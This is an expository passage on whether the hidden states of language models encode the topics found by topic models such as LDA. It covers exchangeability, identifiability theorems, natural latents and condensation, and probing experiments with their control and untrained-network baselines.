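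Real text only partly satisfies the exchangeability assumption, and a language model gets much of its accuracy from word order. Zhang and colleagues reply that some parts of language are partially exchangeable. A list of fruits means the same in any order, and the sentences of a paragraph may contribute to its subject more or less independently. The researchers expect the argument to hold approximately for topics, which depend little on word order. This is a hypothesis for natural text, and they tested it with probes.

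De Finetti's theorem guarantees that some $\theta$ exists, but $\theta$ need not describe topics. For a sequence of words, it can always be the document's own long-run word frequencies. LDA adds the assumption that twenty topics, mixed in different proportions, produce the frequencies of every document. Articles about Hurricane Katrina presumably mention New Orleans and levees far more often than other hurricane articles do, and a good predictor will use this difference, perhaps by keeping track of the particular storm. In that case, a researcher could work out the weather topic's share from the hidden state even though the network doesn't compute that share on the way to its prediction.

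### What a perfect predictor has to keep

How much of the posterior has to be in the hidden state, and in what form? Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, answer with the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to the unknown quantity. A summary $s$ is sufficient for prediction if

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

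They argue that for exchangeable data, a perfect predictor's final hidden state must be a sufficient statistic for $\theta$ and so determine the whole posterior.

That claim strongly constrains what information a network must hold, but only weakly constrains how the network arranges it. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, *storm* and *vote*. The number of words so far and the number of those that are *storm* are then sufficient. A network that keeps these two counts can predict perfectly, though neither count corresponds to a topic. Any reversible transformation of the two counts is also sufficient.

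Even the claim about information needs qualifying, because predicting a single next word requires less than the full posterior. Suppose the vocabulary gains a third word, *the*. One topic gives *storm*, *vote* and *the* probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the other gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and every mixture of the two is equally likely beforehand. If one document opens with ten *the*s and another with five *storm*s and five *vote*s, the expected mixture is half and half in both, so the next word has the same probabilities. The estimate is more certain in the second document, because its ten words are informative and support an even mixture. If the next word is *storm*, the probability of another *storm* therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.28 in the first document but only to about 0.267 in the second.

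A predictor must eventually make this distinction, but its last hidden state needn't contain it, because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can use the earlier words again when it processes the next position. The argument therefore shows only that the last hidden state must contain the expected mixture, provided that no topic is a weighted combination of the others.

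The 2024 paper also covers text whose hidden state changes, as when an article moves from the storm to the relief effort. A model predicting such text should keep the posterior over the state that will produce the next word. If real articles work like this, then near the end of the hurricane article, representing that the current topic is the relief effort would probably help a language model more than representing the topic proportions of the whole article, which LDA reports.

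### Two sets of topics for the same documents

Knowing the expected mixture would still not reveal the topics, and the vocabulary of *storm* and *vote* is enough to show why. Let one topic produce the two words with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and the other with (0.2, 0.8). Let $w$ be a document's weight on the first topic, and suppose that $w$ always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The probability that any given word is *storm* is

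$$q = 0.8w + 0.2(1 - w) = 0.2 + 0.6w.$$

Now take the less extreme topics (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65), and give the first of them the weight $v = 2w - 0.5$, which lies between 0 and 1. The probability of *storm* becomes

$$0.65v + 0.35(1 - v) = 0.35 + 0.3v = 0.35 + 0.3(2w - 0.5) = 0.2 + 0.6w.$$

Every document has the same probability under both descriptions, so no amount of text can decide between them.

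The same thing can happen with any number of topics. *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks*, by Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024), writes a topic model as a product of matrices, $M = AX$. The columns of $A$ are the topics, the columns of $X$ are the documents' mixtures, and $M$ contains the word probabilities of each document. For any invertible matrix $T$,

$$AX = (AT)(T^{-1}X),$$

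so $AT$ is an equally good set of topics whenever both factors on the right still consist of valid probabilities. In the two-word example, $T$ has 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, which blends each topic with a quarter of the other.

LDA's Dirichlet prior determines which topics it favours. The prior allows every weight from 0 to 1, and with $\alpha = 1$ it spreads two-topic weights evenly over that range. If $v$ is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, LDA will favour the (0.65, 0.35) topics, given enough long documents. But the user chose this prior for convenience, and a language model trained on the same documents need not favour the same topics.

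Probing cannot show which of the two pairs of topics the network uses. Suppose a linear probe recovers $w$ from a hidden state $h$ as $a \cdot h + b$. Then $2a \cdot h + 2b - 0.5$ recovers $v$, and the two probes explain exactly the same share of the variation in their targets. With two topics, both probes use the same direction in the hidden state. With more topics, the probes for the alternative topics use different directions, each a weighted combination of the original ones, and still do equally well. A researcher who had fitted only the (0.8, 0.2) topics could report that the network "encodes the topics", and a colleague who had fitted only the other pair could report the same with equally good evidence.

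### Anchor words

One way to make the topics unique is to assume that each has an anchor word, a word with probability at least $p$ in that topic and zero in all others, where $p > 0$ is the same for every topic. Wei and colleagues take this condition from 2012 work by Sanjeev Arora and others.

To see why this helps, suppose that *cyclone* occurs only in the weather topic. Every occurrence of *cyclone* then comes from weather, so the other words in those documents show what company the weather topic keeps. Write $p(j \mid i)$ for the probability that a second word drawn from the same document is $j$ when the first is $i$, and $a_k$ for the anchor word of topic $k$. Then

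$$p(j \mid i) = \sum_k p(k \mid i)\; p(j \mid a_k),$$

where $p(k \mid i)$ is the probability that an occurrence of word $i$ comes from topic $k$. Each word's profile of companions is thus an average of the anchor words' profiles. The anchors are the corners of the cloud of profiles, and the data alone determine where the corners are, as long as the topics' shares vary independently enough that no anchor's profile is an average of the others. An algorithm can count which words occur together, find the corners, express every other word as a blend of them, and use Bayes' rule to turn $p(k \mid i)$ into the topics' word probabilities.

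In the two-word example, neither pair of topics has anchor words, since both words occur in every topic. If the topics must have anchors, only one description of the same documents is possible, and it differs from the previous two. One topic consists entirely of *storm*, the other consists entirely of *vote*, and the weight equals $q$.

| Topics, as probabilities of *storm* and *vote* | Weight on the first topic | Range of the weight |
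|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | $w$ | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65) | $v = 2w - 0.5$ | 0 to 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | $q = 0.2 + 0.6w$ | 0.35 to 0.65 |

The anchor condition picks out the last row by assumption. If the (0.8, 0.2) topics had actually generated the documents, the method would still fit the data perfectly but return the wrong topics.

The anchor-word assumption is more plausible in a large vocabulary, since specialised words are common. It can still fail for words that look safe. *Hurricane* is a poor anchor for weather in Wikipedia because it is also the name of a British fighter aircraft and appears in articles about the Second World War. The assumption also has a practical advantage, because without it, finding the topics that make the corpus most probable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Uniqueness among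 topic models is of limited use for a comparison with a language model, though. It ensures that two researchers who both assume anchor words will look for the same topics, but it does not establish whether the network divides the corpus that way.

### Natural latents

The three weights in the table differ, but anyone who knows one of them can calculate the others. Perhaps we should require only that the variables of two models can be calculated from each other in the same way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks whether models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into one another, and points to a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, as a first answer.

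The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latent variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Both latent variables must satisfy mediation, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing what Bob's is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. A latent variable satisfies redundancy if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it on their own. They call a latent variable with both properties a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are almost independent.

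The proof is short in the exact case. Redundancy means that $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Given any value of Bob's latent variable $\Lambda^B$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant for that value of $\Lambda^B$. $\Lambda^B$ therefore determines $\Lambda^A$. The converse assumes that $\Lambda^A$ is determined by any mediating latent variable Bob might choose. He could choose $X_1$ itself, because it trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$, or he could choose $X_2$ for the same reason. Each observable must therefore determine $\Lambda^A$ by itself.

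Real data satisfy such conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors measured in bits. If mediation holds to within $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and each observable leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda^A$, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails was more common), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Mediation is exact because the flips are independent given the bias. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

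A document can stand in for the coin if one treats its two halves as the observables. In the two-word example mediation again holds exactly, since the words are independent once $w$ is fixed. Redundancy requires each half to reveal $w$. If a share $\hat{q}$ of the $n$ words in one half is *storm*, the natural estimate of $w$ is $(\hat{q} - 0.2)/0.6$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}}{0.6} \approx \frac{0.83}{\sqrt{n}}$$

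when $q$ is near 0.5. With 10 words this is about 0.26, more than half of the entire range from 0.25 to 0.75, so the two halves will often suggest quite different mixtures. With 1,000 words it is about 0.026, and the halves will nearly agree.

No finite text determines a continuous weight exactly, so the theorem applies to a coarser variable, such as whether *storm* makes up at least half of the words in the first half. The coin result applies here with one adjustment. Only coins with a bias near 0.5 contribute to the uncertainty, and such cases are $1/0.3$ times as common here because $q$ ranges only from 0.35 to 0.65. With 1,000 words in each half, the remaining uncertainty is therefore about $0.058/0.3 \approx 0.19$ bits out of one bit, and the general bound is 0.39 bits. With ten words per half, nearly the whole bit remains uncertain and the bound is useless. Topics of long articles are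 therefore much better candidates for natural latents than topics of social media posts.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a translation between latent variables, not identical clusters. All three weights in the table satisfy mediation and redundancy equally well. Suppose $w$ is spread evenly over its range and a researcher groups all documents with more than 70 per cent of the first topic. The group contains 10 per cent of the documents if the researcher measures the topic by $w$, 30 per cent by $v$, and none by $q$.

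The theorem is harder to apply to LDA and an actual language model. It requires the two models to make the same predictions, but LDA gives a shuffled article the same probability as the original, and a language model doesn't. One could restrict the observables to the word counts of the two halves, but mediation would still be a problem, because the weather share explains only part of what the halves have in common. If *Katrina* occurs in the first half of an article, it is far more likely to occur in the second, even among articles with the same weather share.

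Part of the result still holds, because the argument about independent quantities used only the redundancy of Alice's variable and the mediation of Bob's. Suppose that, after suitable rounding, the weather share is nearly the same in both halves of the articles a language model would generate. Then any latent variable that accounts for all the dependence the language model predicts between the halves must approximately determine the weather share.

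A network can meet that requirement too easily. A verbatim copy of the first half is an acceptable latent variable for Bob, and it determines the weather share because anyone could run LDA on the copy to compute it. A transformer keeps hidden states for all earlier words and can use them at any time, so the guarantee may mean only that the weather share can be computed from the stored text. The guarantee also allows the translation to be any function, including one far too complicated for a linear probe.

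### Condensation

Natural latents describe a single variable that all the observables share. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows multiple latent variables, some shared by many observables and others by few. The review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions by consulting notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A clerk who receives several questions at once must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The manager should put information that several questions share into its own notebook, so that clerks have less to fetch.

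In the probabilistic theory, the questions are observed variables and the notebooks are latent variables. The size of the pile is a sum of entropies, each conditional on the more widely shared latent variables. For any set of questions, this sum is at least their joint entropy, and a condensation that reaches this minimum for every set is called perfect. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) points out that the latent variable shared by repeated flips of one coin is the coin's bias. In the two-word example, the shared latent variable is the document's weight $w$.

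The latent variables of two perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond, but only in bundles. A bundle is a latent variable together with all the more widely shared ones above it, and each bundle is a function of the matching bundle in the other condensation. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) derives the agreement between natural latents as a special case. The layered structure suits topics well, since an article on Hurricane Katrina could have one variable for weather, shared with all storm articles, and a narrower one for that storm.

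However, the conditions are demanding. A small part of the data must be enough to determine each latent variable, which again rules out the mixture of a ten-word text. According to the 2025 review, some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and the theory ignores how much computation is required. Under weaker conditions, the correspondence between variables is looser. In an example from *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), two people summarise the same random walk by recording its position at different branching sequences of cut points. A variable in one summary then has no single counterpart in the other, but a few of the other's variables together nearly determine it. A language model could be related to LDA in this way, with the weather share depending on a few internal variables, none of which represents weather.

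### Hidden states of next-token predictors

Stronger results are available for two models of the same kind. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that calculate the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}.$$

In a GPT-style language model, $f(x)$ is the final hidden state and $g(y)$ is a vector that the model stores for each token. Suppose that two such models, with functions $f, g$ and $f', g'$, make identical predictions. For any two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives

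$$(g'(y_A) - g'(y_B)) \cdot f'(x) = (g(y_A) - g(y_B)) \cdot f(x).$$

If hidden states consist of $M$ numbers, $M$ such pairs of tokens give $M$ equations. Put the difference vectors into the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$, so that the equations read $L'^{\top} f'(x) = L^{\top} f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$f'(x) = (L'^{\top})^{-1} L^{\top} f(x),$$

and one model's hidden states are a linear transformation of the other's. Invertibility requires at least $M + 1$ sufficiently varied tokens. Language models easily have enough: GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the hidden states of its smallest version have 768 numbers.

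With the vocabulary of *storm* and *vote*, $M$ can be 1. The final hidden state of any perfect predictor is then a constant multiple of $\log(\hat{q}/(1 - \hat{q}))$, where $\hat{q}$ is the predicted probability of *storm*, and the theorem leaves only the constant undetermined. Over the range in question, this logarithm is almost linear in $w$, and equally so in $v$, so linear probes for both will work well and the network represents neither better than the other.

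For two language models with identical predictions, a linear probe for the weather share must therefore succeed on both or fail on both. Their clusters can still differ, because a linear transformation can change the distances between hidden states. Suppose one model's hidden states form two groups along one axis, and the transformation shrinks this axis a hundredfold while stretching another. A clustering algorithm may then divide the second model's hidden states along the stretched axis and miss the original groups.

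LDA doesn't belong to this family of models. It calculates a word's probability as a weighted sum over topics, whereas in a language model the logarithm of the probability is linear in the hidden state, apart from a normalising term. So a theorem that relates language models to each other doesn't imply that LDA's topic mixture is a linear function of their hidden states.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect hidden states with the process that generated the text. They assume that discrete human-interpretable concepts $c$ produce both the context and the next token, and give topics such as sports and politics as an example. Under their conditions, the final hidden state is approximately

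$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b,$$

a linear function of the log posterior probabilities of all possible combinations of concepts. This would explain why linear probes so often work. It concerns how probable it is that a text is about weather, which fits topic models that assign each document a single topic better than LDA's proportions.

The conditions are hard to meet in practice. The context and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. The hidden state must also have as many numbers as there are combinations of concept values, and there must be at least one more token than that. Ten yes-or-no concepts already have 1,024 combinations, more than the 768 numbers in small GPT-2's hidden states. Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem on real language models with 27 contrasts, including adjectives and their comparatives, and countries and their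 capitals. These are properties of single words, so the results are little evidence about document topics. The theorem also assumes that a particular set of concepts generated the text. If LDA's topics did, the hidden state contains their log posteriors, but whether they did is still in question.

All these results about hidden states assume exactly equal or perfect predictions, which trained networks don't have. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee linearly related hidden states. They measure the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and closely related to the loss that language models minimise. They start with a model whose output vectors $g(y)$ all have the same length. They build a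 second model by exchanging these vectors among the outputs and moving the hidden states so that each input stays as close to its own most likely output as before. For a suitable exchange, no linear transformation connects the original hidden states to the new ones. As the output vectors get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the same output for each input, so the KL divergence between their predictions approaches zero.

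In a simulated example, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the vectors from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average correlation between the two sets of hidden states, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001. A correlation of 1 would mean that they were linearly equivalent.

The reason is that models can differ on unlikely outputs. Halfway through a hurricane article, two language models may agree closely on *landfall* and *winds*, while one gives *sonata* a probability of one in a million and the other one in a billion. This difference hardly affects the loss, but it does affect the hidden state, because every log probability depends on $f(x)$. A topic model of the training text doesn't show how a particular network arranges such unlikely words.

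Nielsen and colleagues observed a similar rearrangement in image classifiers. The cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one training run, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. The two classifiers performed about equally well (test losses of 1.19 and 1.18), but their predictions were not nearly equal (KL divergence of about 1.1), so this is weaker evidence than the theorem.

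They also define a stricter distance that counts unlikely outputs too, based on how log probabilities vary across inputs and outputs. If this distance between two models is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match. For hidden states with 768 numbers, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00065, and even the classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states were too far apart for it to apply. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer together on this distance and had more similar hidden states, so ordinary training may produce more agreement than in the worst case. The theory covers only the final hidden state and the output vectors. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem for the earlier layers, where a network could also represent a topic.

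## Experiments that decode topics from a language model's hidden states

If the de Finetti argument holds approximately for real text, a linear probe should decode LDA's topic mixtures from a language model's hidden states. Researchers have trained such probes since 2023, and the probes generally succeed. Their success is hard to interpret because probes also do well when applied to plain word vectors or untrained networks, and when decoding topics that few readers would recognise.

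### Topic mixtures in transformers

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2023 and extended the work in a 2025 journal version. They generated a synthetic corpus using LDA's generative process, so they knew each document's true topic mixture. They trained a transformer on this corpus, then trained a linear probe to recover each document's mixture from the transformer's hidden states. The score is the share of documents for which the probe correctly identifies the largest topic. With the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ at 0.5, the probe scored 82.8 per cent. This is close to the 87 per cent scored by LDA itself, which is a reasonable upper limit because LDA's assumptions exactly match how the documents were generated.

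A probe on plain word embeddings did slightly better than the transformer, with 85.8 per cent. Such embeddings give each word one fixed vector $e_w$, whatever its context. Suppose a researcher averages them over a document, and let $f_w$ be the share of the document's words that are $w$. A linear probe with weights $a$ then computes

$$a \cdot \sum_w f_w\, e_w = \sum_w f_w\,(a \cdot e_w).$$

In effect, the probe gives every word a score for the weather topic and averages the scores. If *storm* scores 8, *island* scores 2 and all other words score 0, a 100-word text with five *storm*s and three *island*s gets 0.46. This average works well on LDA's documents, where word order carries no information, and the embeddings need to do little more than distinguish one word from another. The transformer's 82.8 per cent therefore shows that its layers preserve the evidence about the mixture, but not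 that they compute the mixture.

The true topic mixture of a real article is unknown, so the probe's target for WikiText-103 was the output of LDA with twenty topics. The probe identified LDA's largest topic for 88.5 per cent of documents with GPT-2 Large and for 58.1 per cent with a GPT-2 with random weights. Guessing at random among twenty topics would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the random network achieved more than half of GPT-2 Large's improvement over chance. The random network gives each token its own random vector, and a probe trained on enough labelled articles can learn which vectors go with hurricanes and which with music.

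Training accounts for much of the remaining 30 points, but some of that gain may come from similarities between individual words. A trained network gives *storm* and *cyclone* similar vectors, so a probe trained on articles that mention *storm* can also work on an article that only mentions *cyclone*. The network can have these similar vectors without representing how much of an article is about weather.

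Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which a topic model fitted to one corpus supplied the target topic mixtures for documents from another. The language model, the documents and the type of probe stayed the same, so only the fit between topics and corpus changed. This control tests whether decoding depends on having topics that suit the documents, but it doesn't establish that the language model divides the corpus the way the topic model does. Topics from another corpus may be harder to decode because few of their words occur in the documents, which makes the target noisy.

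The researchers say their topic model is unlikely to match the language model's own analysis of topics. GPT-2 Large and LDA disagree on 11.5 per cent of documents, so these disagreements are not necessarily mistakes by GPT-2 Large. They could also agree on the other 88.5 per cent even if GPT-2 Large used quite different topics, as long as LDA's topics were easy to calculate from them.

### Information that the network no longer needs

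A more informative control tests for information that the network had but didn't need. Zhang and colleagues used one in the 2024 version of their work on sufficient statistics. They trained small transformers on sequences from a source that moves between four unseen states, each with its own probability distribution over 64 tokens. To predict the next token well, the network should estimate which state will produce it. Probes recovered this estimate from the current hidden state with 90.8 per cent accuracy.

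One token later, the network has to predict from a new state, and the old estimate is out of date. When the researchers probed the later hidden state for the old estimate, accuracy fell to 66.6 per cent, although the network still had access to every token the estimate depended on. Both the earlier accuracy and this one are averages over ten seeds, and this one varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 21 points).

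Another test used sequences of random numbers. After ten numbers, probes could recover the mean and spread of all ten from the hidden state. They could recover the tenth number precisely, but the first nine only roughly. The network had apparently kept a summary of the list rather than a copy, even though its hidden state consisted of 128 numbers and had ample room for all ten.

These results support the theory better than a single high score does, because they compare information that prediction requires with similar information that it doesn't. A researcher could make the same comparison on real articles by testing whether the topic of the next passage is easier to decode than the topic mixture of the whole article.

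### A language model and a topic model trained on the same corpora

Several groups have built language models that contain a topic model, hoping that topics would supply information about the whole document. The basic language model was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Earlier papers reported that adding topics improved prediction. In *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023) retested four of these hybrids against LSTMs of matching size on news articles (APNEWS), film reviews (IMDB), the British National Corpus (BNC) and WikiText-2.

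They measured prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per word. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. On APNEWS, a hybrid called TDLM reached 53.7, while the matching LSTM reached 53.5. In most of the other comparisons, the scores were about as close or the LSTM did better. One hybrid beat its LSTM on film reviews (64.8 to 66.6) but did worse on the British National Corpus (97.7 to 88.8). The gains reported earlier came largely from comparisons with weak baselines, such as LSTMs that were given only the current sentence. Some evaluations had also given the topic model words from later in the document.

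To find out why topics didn't help, the researchers took the ordinary LSTM's hidden state at the start of each 30-word chunk and trained a linear probe to predict the topic proportions that TDLM inferred from the same preceding words. They repeated this with an LSTM that had random weights.

| Corpus | Variance explained, trained LSTM | Variance explained, untrained LSTM | Largest topic found, trained LSTM | Largest topic found, untrained LSTM |
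|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNEWS | 62% | 13% | 34% | 4% |
| IMDB | 40% | 2% | 18% | 3% |
| BNC | 38% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| WikiText-2 | 35% | 2% | 51% | 13% |

Two separate models learned from the same articles, and the topics of one could be partly decoded from the other. This resembles the case of a developer who fits topics to a training corpus and wants to know whether the language model trained on it also contains them. However, unlike a pure topic model such as LDA, TDLM learns to predict the next word as well as to model a document's words, so its topics may suit a next-word predictor better than LDA's would.

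In the table, the probe explains the most variance on APNEWS but finds the largest topic most often on WikiText-2. One reason may be that the probe predicts the logarithms of the topic shares. On that scale, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, so some of the 62 per cent of variance explained may come from topics that are barely present in the text.

The result for a second hybrid, TopicRNN, is evidence against treating decodability as a sign of a concept. TopicRNN's topics were largely incoherent. Their NPMI on APNEWS was −0.33, which means that their top words occurred together less often than chance would predict, while LDA's topics scored 0.125. A probe on the trained LSTM still explained 23 per cent of the variance in the TopicRNN topic proportions, compared with 2 per cent for a probe on the untrained one. A trained network's hidden states will probably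 contain information about any topic that is a reasonably regular function of the words, whether or not the topic means anything to a reader.

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why adding topics didn't improve prediction: the LSTM already has some topic information, and predicting the next word doesn't require the exact topic proportions. The perplexities don't show whether the LSTM uses the topic information it has, because adding topics wouldn't help a model that already used them fully or one that didn't need them.

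### Topic-aware probing

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, test how much topic helps a probe decode other properties, whereas the experiments so far decoded topic itself. They sort sentences into topics with latent semantic indexing, an older method based on which words occur together. They then train a probe on sentences from one topic and test it on new sentences from that topic and on sentences from the others. If the score drops on the other topics, topic presumably helped. They average the results over ten topic models, ranging from 5 to 50 topics, to avoid depending on one model.

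They applied the method to every layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a newer model of the same kind. The first task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, which shouldn't depend on topic. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. BERT's best layer scored 0.945 on the topic used in training and 0.936 on other topics, so the method passed this check.

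The main task was to tell whether an expression is an idiom or meant literally. For example, "blow a trumpet" is literal when an angel does it and idiomatic when people praise themselves. The dataset had 2,566 sentences, covering 53 such expressions in total. The comparison included random vectors and averaged GloVe vectors, which are fixed word embeddings computed from co-occurrence counts.

| Input to the probe | Same topic | Other topics |
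|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa, best layer | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that BERT and RoBERTa distinguish idioms primarily by identifying and encoding topic. Performance does drop on new topics, but "primarily" seems too strong. BERT's best layer scores 0.36 above chance on the same topic and 0.27 above on other topics, so it keeps three quarters of its advantage. GloVe keeps only 57 per cent.

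The drop may also come less from topic than from particular expressions. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher measured how evenly their topic models spread sentences across topics, on a scale from 0 (all in one topic) to 1 (perfectly even). Idiomatic sentences scored 0.85 and literal ones 0.81, but sentences with the same expression averaged only 0.39, so they tended to land in the same topic. The other topics therefore often contained expressions that were missing from the topic a probe was trained on. The researchers acknowledge this overlap but argue that the effects of topic and expression are not identical, because the topics depend on all the words in a sentence.

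Their tests on eight further tasks raise a similar doubt. With GloVe, the score dropped most, from 0.86 to 0.79, on judging whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, although grammatical number has no obvious connection with subject matter. The probe had presumably learned which particular nouns are plural, and other topics use other nouns. The language models also tended to score higher on tasks more sensitive to topic, but the correlations were only 0.28 for BERT and 0.33 for RoBERTa. With about ten tasks, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

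Even a clear drop would show only what helps the probe, a separately trained classifier, recognise idioms from BERT's hidden states. The experiment did not measure whether topic information affects how BERT performs its own task of filling in masked words.

### Control tasks

If a hidden state preserves its input, a flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn to extract nearly any property of that input, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned from its labels more than what the language model learned from text.

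*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* compares a probe's accuracy on a linguistic task with its accuracy on a control task that has no linguistic content. In the linguistic task, the probe uses hidden states from ELMo, an early language model built from LSTMs, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a fixed, randomly chosen tag, so *storm* might be a preposition wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the linguistic task minus the accuracy on the control task.

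A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe can learn almost any tagging of the vocabulary, so its slightly higher accuracy on real tags doesn't make it the better probe. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining such probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

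Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer appears to represent a property better. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can use it as a shortcut.

A control task for topics could scramble the vocabulary, so that in the weather topic *sonata* might take the probability of *hurricane*, and *goalkeeper* that of *winds*. The researcher would recompute each article's mixture from the scrambled topics and train the same probe on the result. If the probe did nearly as well, its success with the real weather topic would mostly come from counting words. The comparison needs some care because *sonata* and *goalkeeper* seldom occur together, so the scrambled topic's share might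 hardly vary between articles. Swapping topic models between datasets is a milder test, because the words in each foreign topic still tend to occur together in the dataset it came from.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using baselines for probes but criticises how Hewitt and Liang construct their control tasks. The English word *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A probe therefore does best on the control task by just memorising each word's tag, which makes the task an unnatural comparison for grammar.

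*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The hidden states contain the identity of each word, so they also contain any random property that depends only on word identity. A high score on random tags is therefore partly due to the hidden states and not only to the probe.

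The same difficulty is worse for topics. Hewitt and Liang can partly separate grammar from vocabulary because the same word takes different tags in different sentences. LDA calculates an article's topic mixture only from its word counts, so no experiment can hold the word counts fixed and vary the LDA target. A control can only compare LDA's topics with other functions of the same counts.

Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the correct answer. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from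 the same position. On the ranking score used in the idiom experiment, the real probes beat their controls by an average of 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and by slightly more, 0.284, with LLaMA 3.1 8B.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Probing an untrained network with random weights shows how much of the answer is available before the network has learned anything, whereas a control task with random labels tests how much the probe can learn by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should compare every probing result with one from an untrained network. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a BERT model with entirely random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance.

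The untrained baseline matters more for some properties than for others. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy from an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors, almost exactly its score on ELMo's second layer. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similarly small gap for a network that designs molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained one, on the same 32,054 molecules. Training clearly had an effect, since only the trained network could generate good molecules, but these probes couldn't detect it.

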